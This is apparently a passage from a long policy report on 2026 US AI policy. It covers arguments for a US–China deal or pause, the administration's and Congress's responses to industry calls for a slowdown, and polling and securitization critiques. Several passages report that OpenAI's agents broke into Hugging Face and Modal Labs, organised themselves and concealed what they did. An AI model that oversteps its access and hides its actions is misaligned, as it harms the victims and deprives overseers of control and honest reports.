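Lifland thinks researchers will need many years, not just one or two, to know with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI do what people intend, even with AI's help. The American lead is far too short for that, so he concludes that a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate.

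Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe. If a year is enough, the US lead could cover most of that time, and modest controls could provide the rest. If it takes ten years, every estimate of the lead is far too short. Neither can prove his figure, because nobody has yet made a superintelligent system safe. An official who is unsure should prefer plans that work in both cases, which is a reason to seek a deal early rather than after the lead is gone.

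But if the US went first and paused completely for six months while China kept going, it would lose six months of its lead. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes a way for a single company to limit such a loss. The company would stop its capability research, move staff to safety work and products, and resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. A country could limit its pause in a similar way. But Irving notes that a conditional pause is not necessarily easier to arrange, because someone has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others are pausing too.

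China also needs a reason to agree. A deal that holds both countries to the same pace keeps the United States ahead, which appeals to Washington but not to Beijing. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

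Trade is the obvious means of pressure, and chips are where Washington has the most influence. The threat would convince Beijing that it could not continue at full speed if it refused a deal. If China expects a pace of 1 without an agreement, accepting 0.5 is a heavy loss. If it expects 0.6, accepting 0.5 is a much smaller loss, and an end to the chip controls might make up for it.

For this to work, China has to believe that the United States can slow it down and will stop doing so once there is a deal. The first is uncertain for the reasons Brundage and Werner give. The second conflicts with the position of most China hawks, who want export controls to be permanent. People who want a deal and people who want to win could therefore both support tighter controls this year, then oppose each other once China offered to negotiate.

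Pressure may be unnecessary if China comes to fear AI for its own reasons. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China needs to be properly scared of AI. A government that believed its companies might lose control of a system would have reason to slow down even if it were behind. Brundage and Werner also see a shared interest in survival, and think Trump's preference for transactional deals could make a narrow agreement easier. The White House has taken at least one small step by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded.

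Any deal would need a way to catch cheating. Brundage and Werner suggest that each country track the other's use of computing power, and they point to the Joint Verification Experiment, a Cold War project in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways to check nuclear treaties. The American lead would give the United States time to detect cheating and respond. If China secretly returned to full speed while the United States stayed at half, the United States would lose half a month of its lead for every month the cheating went unnoticed. Six months of undetected cheating would reduce a nine-month lead to six months. That is a serious loss, but American companies could speed up again while still ahead.

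China has no such protection, because any American cheating would leave it further behind. It may therefore insist on stricter inspections than Washington does, including inspections of American data centres.

If the talks failed because Beijing was determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China by other means. He would then face the same limit as Amodei, since the United States could gain only as much time as its lead allowed, plus any time it gained by slowing China.

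## How did the White House and Congress answer the 2026 call for a slowdown?

In the second half of 2026, people at the leading AI companies asked the US government three times to help slow AI down, or at least prepare to. Trump rejected a slowdown each time the subject came up, and Congress passed nothing. But the administration adopted weaker versions of several measures the companies wanted alongside a slowdown.

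### From a letter to a draft law

Employees made the first request in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic then backed it as companies.

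The employees wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to do so yet (Fortune, 2026). The day after their letter came out, Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Amodei's essay of 12 September went further by asking for the slowdown itself. Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI laboratory and xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Amodei followed the essay at the end of November with his outline for a law, which met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry's 2026 post for the conservative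 magazine National Review.

### What Trump, Sacks and Bessent said

Trump first answered the September call in Ireland, where he said that "whoever wins AI wins". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) collects more of his responses from the days that followed. On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the warnings "a hoax" while the audience listened. He promised that robots would not take over the world. On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

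David Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, made a more detailed case. He said that Amodei's call smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies wanted rules to protect them from newer competitors. In a post on 13 September, he wrote that he would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative newspaper the Washington Free Beacon, quoted the post at length, agreed with it, and advised the industry's leaders to "shut up and code".

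Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took his position before Amodei's essay appeared. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Early in September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He was also the official who spent the autumn negotiating with China about AI safety.

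The answers from the White House and Congress raised three separate objections: that China would gain from a slowdown, that the danger is exaggerated, and that the companies asking for a slowdown would profit from it. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

### Would China gain?

The Free Beacon's editors argued that cooperating with China on the pace of AI development would mean "ceding the American edge". They cited a comparison with Robert Oppenheimer, who helped build the atomic bomb and then asked President Truman to put atomic energy under international control. Truman called him a "crybaby scientist".

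But the editorial was attacking a joint slowdown, which would shrink the US lead only if China cheated. The editors would have to show that China could cheat without the United States noticing. That is possible, but it is an argument for better inspections. The July letter is even harder to attack on these grounds, because developing a way to inspect a data centre doesn't slow anyone down.

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, a commentary for UnHerd, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks China already leads in open-weight models, and reports that Qwen, a Chinese model, had three billion downloads in six months. Amodei's plan assumes that a model can be withdrawn if it turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can withdraw one that the public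 has already downloaded. On this view, the plan would keep American companies out of a market that China is winning.

This is a real drawback of the plan, though perhaps a smaller one than Leavy suggests. Downloads are a rough measure of influence, because automated systems make many of them. And if the limits applied only to frontier models, American companies could still publish weaker ones. Shortly before the July letter, Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as Willison noted. But a developer in Kenya or Brazil who wants the best free model would probably still choose a Chinese one if American companies published only their older models.

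China's statements complicate the objection. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed any global regulation that could stifle it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may want rules because they would restrain whoever is ahead, as a sceptic in Washington would say. The United States could find out by proposing limits that also bind Chinese laboratories, with inspections, and seeing whether Xi still wants them. It has not publicly made such an offer.

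### Is the danger exaggerated?

Trump did not explain why he thought the warnings were a hoax. Huang has also dismissed AI risks as overblown.

The best evidence against them is that OpenAI's agents had already hacked Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, in July, according to Axios. Martin, who used to work on national-security reviews at the Treasury, adds that the agents organised themselves and concealed what they were doing. He also cites an Anthropic report about users in unnamed countries who had tried to use Claude for research that could help with biological weapons.

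None of this proves Amodei's forecast that agents could soon take over the internet's computers, which goes far beyond two break-ins by one company's agents. An official could reasonably accept that the incidents happened and still think the forecast too pessimistic. That official would be disputing how much caution to take, which doesn't justify calling the whole subject a hoax.

The administration's conduct doesn't fit the word either. In June the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos because of their hacking skills. On 29 September, fifteen days after the phone call to Huang, Trump signed the Accord, which includes a request that companies guard against models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. In Shenzhen he said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. His officials also speak freely of danger when the models are Chinese. In November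 Bessent called Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said the American lead was the best defence against them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The administration accepts that AI can be dangerous in the hands of an enemy or a criminal. It has been much less willing to accept that an American company might lose control of its own system, although the text of the Accord allows for that possibility.

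### Would the companies profit?

Trump and Sacks gave nearly opposite accounts of the companies' motives. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that, strongly implemented, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought the rules would help the companies. Both could be right only if the companies were asking for strict rules but expected them to be weak in practice.

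Sacks's theory is plausible because large companies can afford paperwork more easily than small ones. If outside evaluators and risk assessments cost $50 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Congress could exempt companies that are far from the frontier, but a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still have to pay.

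In the short term, though, the September call looked expensive for the people who made it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and Martin notes that AI stocks fell that week. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. A company that only wanted protection from start-ups could have asked for it without telling investors that its product might be out of control.

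Sacks said the companies had a second motive, their "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. He is probably right, but that hardly discredits them. A chemical company that fears lawsuits has a real reason to want safer tanks, and its fear suggests that its lawyers think an accident is possible.

### Could each company slow down alone?

Sacks's strongest argument was that companies don't need the government. He argued that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably, so after the Hugging Face incident it was "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some power for reliability. He also accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly could well break that law, which is one reason Amodei asked for the government's support.

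The letter's signers had already written that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company or country from slowing first. Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose two AI companies are worth $1 trillion each, and a serious AI disaster caused by either would make both worthless. A company that slowed down alone would lose a tenth of its value to the other.

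| What the companies do | Chance of a disaster | Expected value of each company |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10% | $900 billion |
| Both slow down | 5% | $950 billion |
| Only one slows down | 8% | $828 billion for the slower one, $1,012 billion for the other |

A company is worth more if it races, whatever its competitor does. If the competitor also races, the company is worth $900 billion instead of $828 billion, and if the competitor slows down, it is worth $1,012 billion instead of $950 billion. Both companies therefore race, although each would be worth $50 billion more if both slowed down.

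Sacks would be right under different assumptions. Suppose a disaster ruins only the company that caused it, and slowing down cuts that company's risk from 10% to 5%. The company should then slow down alone if this costs less than about 5% of its value. Customers who prefer reliable models would lower the cost further. Some evidence also supports Sacks. Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own training, which no law required.

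But OpenAI paused after an accident, when the benefit of caution was obvious. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, most of the harm would fall on people who had never bought anything from its maker. The companies have a good case that they need a common rule for harms of that size. If Congress wrote the rule, as Amodei proposed in November, the companies could follow it without forming a cartel.

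### A hotline with China

The administration was more willing to talk to Beijing than Trump's remarks suggested. Talks with China were also the part of Amodei's plan that the companies had influenced least, because the talks had begun before any of the year's appeals. Trump and Xi agreed in May that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A week before the employees' letter, the press reported plans for a September meeting, with Bessent leading for the United States. One consultant expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

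On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xi then came to Washington for a state visit. Late on Friday 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

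China published a matching statement the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one calls the technology AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each would have to disclose.

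The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. In July, Hugging Face reported a break-in, and five days later OpenAI admitted that its own agent was responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have spent those five days preparing to retaliate for what it took to be an American attack. With a channel, Washington could explain what had happened as soon as it knew, but the company would have to tell Washington quickly and Beijing would have to believe the explanation. Beijing is more likely to believe it if officials on both sides already know each other, which is why *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for the two governments to get into the habit of talking.

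Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent took a similar position in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release but wanted "no illusions" about their differences. The dialogue came with no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

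After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This promise is modest because a drone that chooses which trucks to attack during a battle is not launching a major operation. The Pentagon could keep the promise and still build every autonomous weapon it has planned. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting did not describe any specific safety mechanism.

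Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved in Shenzhen (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new limits could strain relations. So far, the two governments have kept talking about AI accidents while fighting over AI chips. That is more encouraging for people who want a hotline than for those who hope to trade chips for a slowdown, because neither side has put the two subjects into one negotiation.

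### Bills without votes

Congress had produced even less. In mid-September, less than seven weeks before the midterm elections, its leaders were saying that someone should act on AI, but Garekar found no firm plans and no will to regulate. The ideas under discussion ranged from rules on biological and nuclear dangers to a ban on superintelligent AI.

Members had already written several bills on frontier AI.

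| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), September 2025 | Make developers submit advanced models to tests run by the Energy Department before deploying them | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), June 2026 | Set federal rules for AI | Released as a discussion draft; not passed |
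| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), July 2026 | Make large developers able to throttle their systems | Not passed |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the most demanding of these. A developer that deployed an advanced model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day, whereas the review in Trump's June order is voluntary. The bill would also assign reviews to a department that already looks after nuclear weapons and has little stake in selling AI.

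The Great American AI Act seemed to have better prospects. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. But industry groups, civil society organisations and labour unions all opposed it. The bill was still a discussion draft in June, meant partly to attract such complaints, so the opposition was not fatal. Still, weakening the rules to satisfy companies is likely to lose the unions, and tightening them would lose the companies.

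All three proposals have sponsors from both parties, so partisanship alone does not explain the lack of votes. Trump's attitude probably matters more. Republican leaders had little reason to schedule a vote on a bill he might veto, especially after he had called the danger a hoax. Republicans will not control the next Congress, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a law on frontier AI will still need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

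### What the companies asked for and what they got

| Request | Result by early December 2026 | Other reasons for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators working inside the companies | Six companies promised in the Accord to hire external auditors | Few; the Accord followed Amodei's essay by 17 days |
| Joint limits on pace | None | |
| Talks with China | A dialogue, an incident channel and, by Bessent's account, a promise about major military operations | The two governments had agreed to talks in May |
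| Tighter export controls | New limits on chips and on renting them abroad | China hawks had wanted these for years, and Nvidia was in the middle of a scandal |

The auditors are the only result clearly due to the companies' appeals, and they are weaker than what was requested. Amodei's evaluators could see a model misbehave while it was still in training, whereas the Accord's auditors only assess a company's controls. The government does not appear to have started a programme to develop the tools requested in the July letter, although the exchange of testing methods with China could contribute something.

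The measures that survived all leave American companies free to train their next models as fast as before. Auditors check a company's controls while research continues, a hotline is useful only after something has gone wrong, and export controls slow China. Someone who cared only about the American lead could support all of these, and the president could arrange them without a vote in Congress. Joint limits on pace were the only request that could not work without delaying American models, and nobody in the administration publicly supported them.

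This outcome complicates Amodei's argument for export controls, which he wanted partly to allow time for a slowdown. The administration has tightened the controls, but Bessent and Trump treat any time gained as part of the US lead, and neither has offered to use any of it to slow down.

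## Do voters want caution, and does a national-security argument persuade them?

Trump and the leaders of Congress declined to slow AI down despite public concern about its pace. About two weeks after Amodei's September essay, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. According to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. Most Republicans (54%) said too fast, as did 76% of Democrats.

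### Speed against safety

Opinion does not seem to have changed much during the year. In February, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before any of the companies' appeals, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, so the two polls are not strictly comparable.

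More people want AI companies to slow down than to stop. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47%, and another 30% wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference for slowing over stopping that month.

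Poll questions about AI caution are more useful when they include a trade-off, because respondents can otherwise say AI is moving too fast without considering what they would give up. Gallup asked such a question in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit group concerned with American competitiveness. According to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI even if that meant slower progress. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

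In a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September 2026, 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation when asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Among Republicans, the split was 73% to 18% (*Trump and AI* (2026)). The question doesn't explain what either choice would involve, so the answers mostly show which word people prefer.

### Questions that mention China

None of those questions included the argument that Trump and Sacks rely on, that the United States must stay ahead of China. Fox News included it in a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, who chose between a careful approach to manage risks to the United States and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose the careful approach, as Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

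| Poll | What caution was up against | Caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | Developing AI as quickly as possible | 80% | 9% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Innovation | 76% | 12% |
| Balara (Fox News), December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |

In Gallup's poll, 11% chose neither side. Excluding them, the split is about 90 to 10 in favor of caution, so support for speed was twice as high in Fox's poll, which named China. Four in five voters in the Fox poll still favored caution. The comparison is rough because Fox polled registered voters instead of all adults, and its question also reminded people that AI carried risks for the country.

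An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, had similar results. It found that the threat of China taking the lead could weaken support for restricting AI at home, but that only a minority favoured rapid development.

Change Research posed the choice more starkly in April 2026, asking 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority did. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. In a poll a year earlier, most voters had also wanted the United States to keep its lead and slow China down. Many people evidently want both safety and a US lead, and choose safety only when asked to pick one.

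People may also see the AI race differently from how officials describe it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% were not sure. In CAISI's tests, Chinese models were several months behind American ones. In another survey that month, Gallup (2026) found that 68% of adults considered themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI. An argument about how to use an eight-month lead will confuse voters who don't think the United States is ahead.

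Pew also asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. 43% called it extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. The age gap was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over saying so but only 26% of those under 30.

### Does a security reason win more support?

These polls show how voters respond when someone uses China as an argument against caution. Supporters of caution instead use national security as a reason to test or restrict models, and there is much less evidence on whether that persuades voters.

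The most useful comparison comes from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Among other questions, it asked whether people supported or opposed these three proposals:

| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| A formal review before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
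| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 56% | 65% |

The national-security version did worst in both parties. Republicans liked it seven points less than safety testing, and Democrats 16 points less. Most people in Washington would expect the opposite, but the proposals differ in more than the reason given for them. Some voters may have pictured intelligence agencies running the tests, or disliked the word "federal". The institute recruited people from online panels that anyone can join, and only about 339 were Republicans, so the seven-point difference could partly be chance.

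A month earlier, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 77% of 750 Republican voters favoured testing advanced AI for national-security risks before release. That is 12 points more than the AI Policy Institute found among Republicans. But ARI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had told respondents that President Trump was considering the plan, so his name may have raised support more than the security reason did.

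In ARI's poll, 77% of Republicans also said they would support Trump negotiating an agreement with China. In a Fox News (2026) poll a week later, six in ten Republicans preferred that the United States act independently on AI regulation rather than coordinate with other countries. The two results are compatible because ARI's question described Trump forcing China to "agree to American rules", which a Republican can support while disliking international coordination.

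The security framing has one clear advantage with the public because it describes the danger more people worry about. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves. In an earlier Gallup survey, 87% of Americans thought AI attacks by foreign governments were at least somewhat likely (Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). But people who worry more about misuse don't necessarily dismiss loss of control. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% agreed that loss of control was a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it.

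A proper test of the security argument would describe the same rule to everyone and vary only the reason given for it. One randomly chosen group would read that the rule protects the country from China, and others that it protects jobs, protects children or prevents human extinction. Any large difference in support between the groups would come from the reason. Published experiments of this kind on AI regulation are rare, so nobody can say with much confidence how many Republicans a security argument persuades.

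Such an experiment would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 70% and 75% support, a pollster needs about 1,250 people in each group, or 5,000 to compare four reasons. Detecting the same difference among Republicans alone would take a total sample of about 15,000 if they make up a third of it. The biggest poll described here had 3,488 respondents.

Ordinary polls can show how much support for a policy depends on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between a local data centre with no AI rules and a ban on it, 57% chose the ban. When the data centre came with safety rules, support for the same ban fell to 38%. That 19-point change from rewording one option is nearly twice the gap in support for speed between the Gallup and Fox News questions.

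### Republicans who object for other reasons

Republican voters are more cautious about AI than the administration is. In a survey in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. ARI asked Republicans to choose between quotations from two of the president's advisers. Bessent's promise to make sure "things stay safe" was preferred by 71%, and 12% sided with Sacks, who wanted to "let the private sector cook". The question mentioned "Big Tech", which probably helped Bessent, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 59-point gap.

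The best-known populist on this subject is Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and now a political podcast host. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. That goes well beyond what the China hawks want, but a similar position is popular with Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 83% of them agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Actual support is probably lower, because people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them.

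The populists' usual reasons, such as jobs, children and the power of a few technology companies, match the public's concerns better than competition with China does. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting American workers, but slightly fewer than half said it of competing with China. Ortutay and Sanders also interviewed a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

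The two wings of the party clashed most openly over state AI laws. Sacks and many investors wanted to override them, while Bannon and Hawley opposed the ten-year ban on such laws that Congress considered in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 20% of Republicans would bar states entirely from regulating AI, although 47% would let them do so only until Congress passes its own law.

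But Republican voters who disagree with Trump's policy don't seem to blame him for it. In *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans put safety first and only 28% thought Trump did, yet Republicans approved of his handling of AI by 40% to 18%, with 42% unsure. On these numbers, a Republican senator has little reason to fear losing primary votes by supporting Trump on AI.

### What the midterms changed

Republicans, who had held both the House and the Senate, lost control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. From January 2027, Democrats will be able to call AI executives to hearings and bring AI bills to a vote, though Trump can still veto them.

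AI probably did not decide the result. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last of 13 issues that people said they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who would presumably have preferred a higher ranking. Bores had been one of the AI industry's main targets and had already lost his race for Congress. That one defeat can't show whether the industry's money caused it, and it certainly doesn't show that his voters wanted less regulation.

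Data centres mattered more. Ortutay and Sanders noted in October that the centres had become prominent in major races. They are a more local issue than frontier models because residents can see the buildings and may worry about the effect on their electricity bills. Only 14% of people in the Annenberg survey expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs. A candidate could campaign against a data centre without having a view on whether AI might escape human control.

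Democrats also started with little advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted them more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party.

### Who needs the security argument?

Most voters don't need a national-security argument for caution, because they already support mandatory testing and slower development for their own reasons. The argument could help a Republican politician answer an opponent who says that regulating AI means surrendering to China, but no poll described here tests that kind of exchange in a campaign.

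Persuading a few security officials can achieve more than persuading another million voters, because the people who care strongly about the details of AI policy are mostly officials, companies and campaign groups. Trump's order of 2 June made government review of new models voluntary. Just over a week later, voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Even a majority that large puts little pressure on a president when voters rank AI below a dozen other subjects.

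That calculation may change in January, when Democrats will decide which AI bills get a vote. Democratic voters care less than Republican voters about leading the world in AI, and in the June survey the national-security version of testing lost far more support among Democrats. An argument chosen to persuade Trump's officials could be the wrong one for Democratic legislators.

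## What is lost when caution is argued as national security?

Supporters of caution use security arguments mainly to persuade officials, and these arguments can change how a government handles an issue. International relations scholars call this change securitization. A leader presents an issue as a threat to survival, and if the audience accepts this, the issue moves out of ordinary politics and officials can act fast and with fewer checks. As *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) summarises the theory, security is a status that people give an issue by successfully describing it as a threat, rather than an objective condition.

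A city that treats a water shortage as an ordinary problem holds hearings about prices and pipes. If the mayor convinces people that the shortage threatens the city's survival, she can ration water overnight, and anyone who objects sounds reckless. Rationing may be the right decision, but residents will have had little say in who gets less water.

Later scholars pointed out that securitization can also happen through routine paperwork, with no emergency. In US AI policy, the June letter that took two of Anthropic's models off the market was an emergency measure, while the rule that only citizens and permanent residents may lead AI Forge projects is routine.

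Critics say that arguing for caution on national-security grounds lowers safety standards, leaves out many harms, gives the state too much secret power and intensifies the race with China.

### Do safety standards fall?

Khlaaf and West (2025) make the first charge most fully in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that the supposed race with China has let AI companies and AI safety groups replace established safety thresholds with weaker ones.

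The main comparison is with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed the first formal methods for analysing the risks of nuclear technology. Engineers estimate how likely an accident is and whom it would hurt. Society then decides, through elected representatives and regulators, how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in everyday life, and a far lower design target.

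Starr thought that experts who measure risk take over the public's job when they also decide how much risk is acceptable, and he considered this a mark of autocracy. Khlaaf and West think AI companies now do both, because they design the tests and choose the passing score.

Safety engineers have formal levels for how often a system may fail when someone needs it:

| Safety integrity level | Failures allowed in 10,000 uses |
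|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 to 100 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | No more than 1 |

The targeting software in the earlier example, which got 100 of 10,000 targets wrong, would fall on the border between levels 1 and 2. The comparison is loose, because engineers use these levels for systems such as emergency shutdowns, but it shows how demanding the older standards are.

Khlaaf and West would also object to the example itself, because it judged the software against human analysts. They reject average human performance as a safety threshold, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. An officer may know from experience which mistakes a tired analyst makes, but has no such experience with a new model.

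Their other comparison is with military engineering. Under a Pentagon standard called MIL-STD-882, engineers must eliminate hazards where they can, reduce the rest, and measure what remains against a threshold. Testers check a system against the requirements of a particular job. Aviation regulators similarly approve individual aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. AI companies, by contrast, often give their models general tests, such as puzzles, which provide little evidence about whether a model can safely help choose targets.

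The companies have also borrowed the engineering term "safety case", which traditionally means an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one use in one setting. Some AI developers and researchers use it to claim, for example, that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or a setting. An officer who sees the term may wrongly assume that the model has met the military's usual standard.

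Khlaaf and West see the same problem in Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large general-purpose models. The task force looked at broad capabilities instead of applying established safety methods, and its work led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

They expect weaker standards to harm the military itself. Commercial models give enemies new routes for sabotage, and errors accumulate when one AI system relies on another's output. If one program translates intercepted calls, a second picks targets and a third estimates civilian casualties, and each is right 95% of the time, all three are right only about 86% of the time. They cite Israel's war in Gaza, where the army used AI models with known weaknesses in Arabic to help identify targets. One of its programs estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, which missed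 children without phones.

In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth ranked slowness as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, which is good evidence for Khlaaf and West's argument. But Starr developed strict thresholds during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so treating a technology as vital to national security doesn't have to lower standards, though rushing does. Khlaaf and West also don't identify any American system that passed a weak test and would have failed a strict one.

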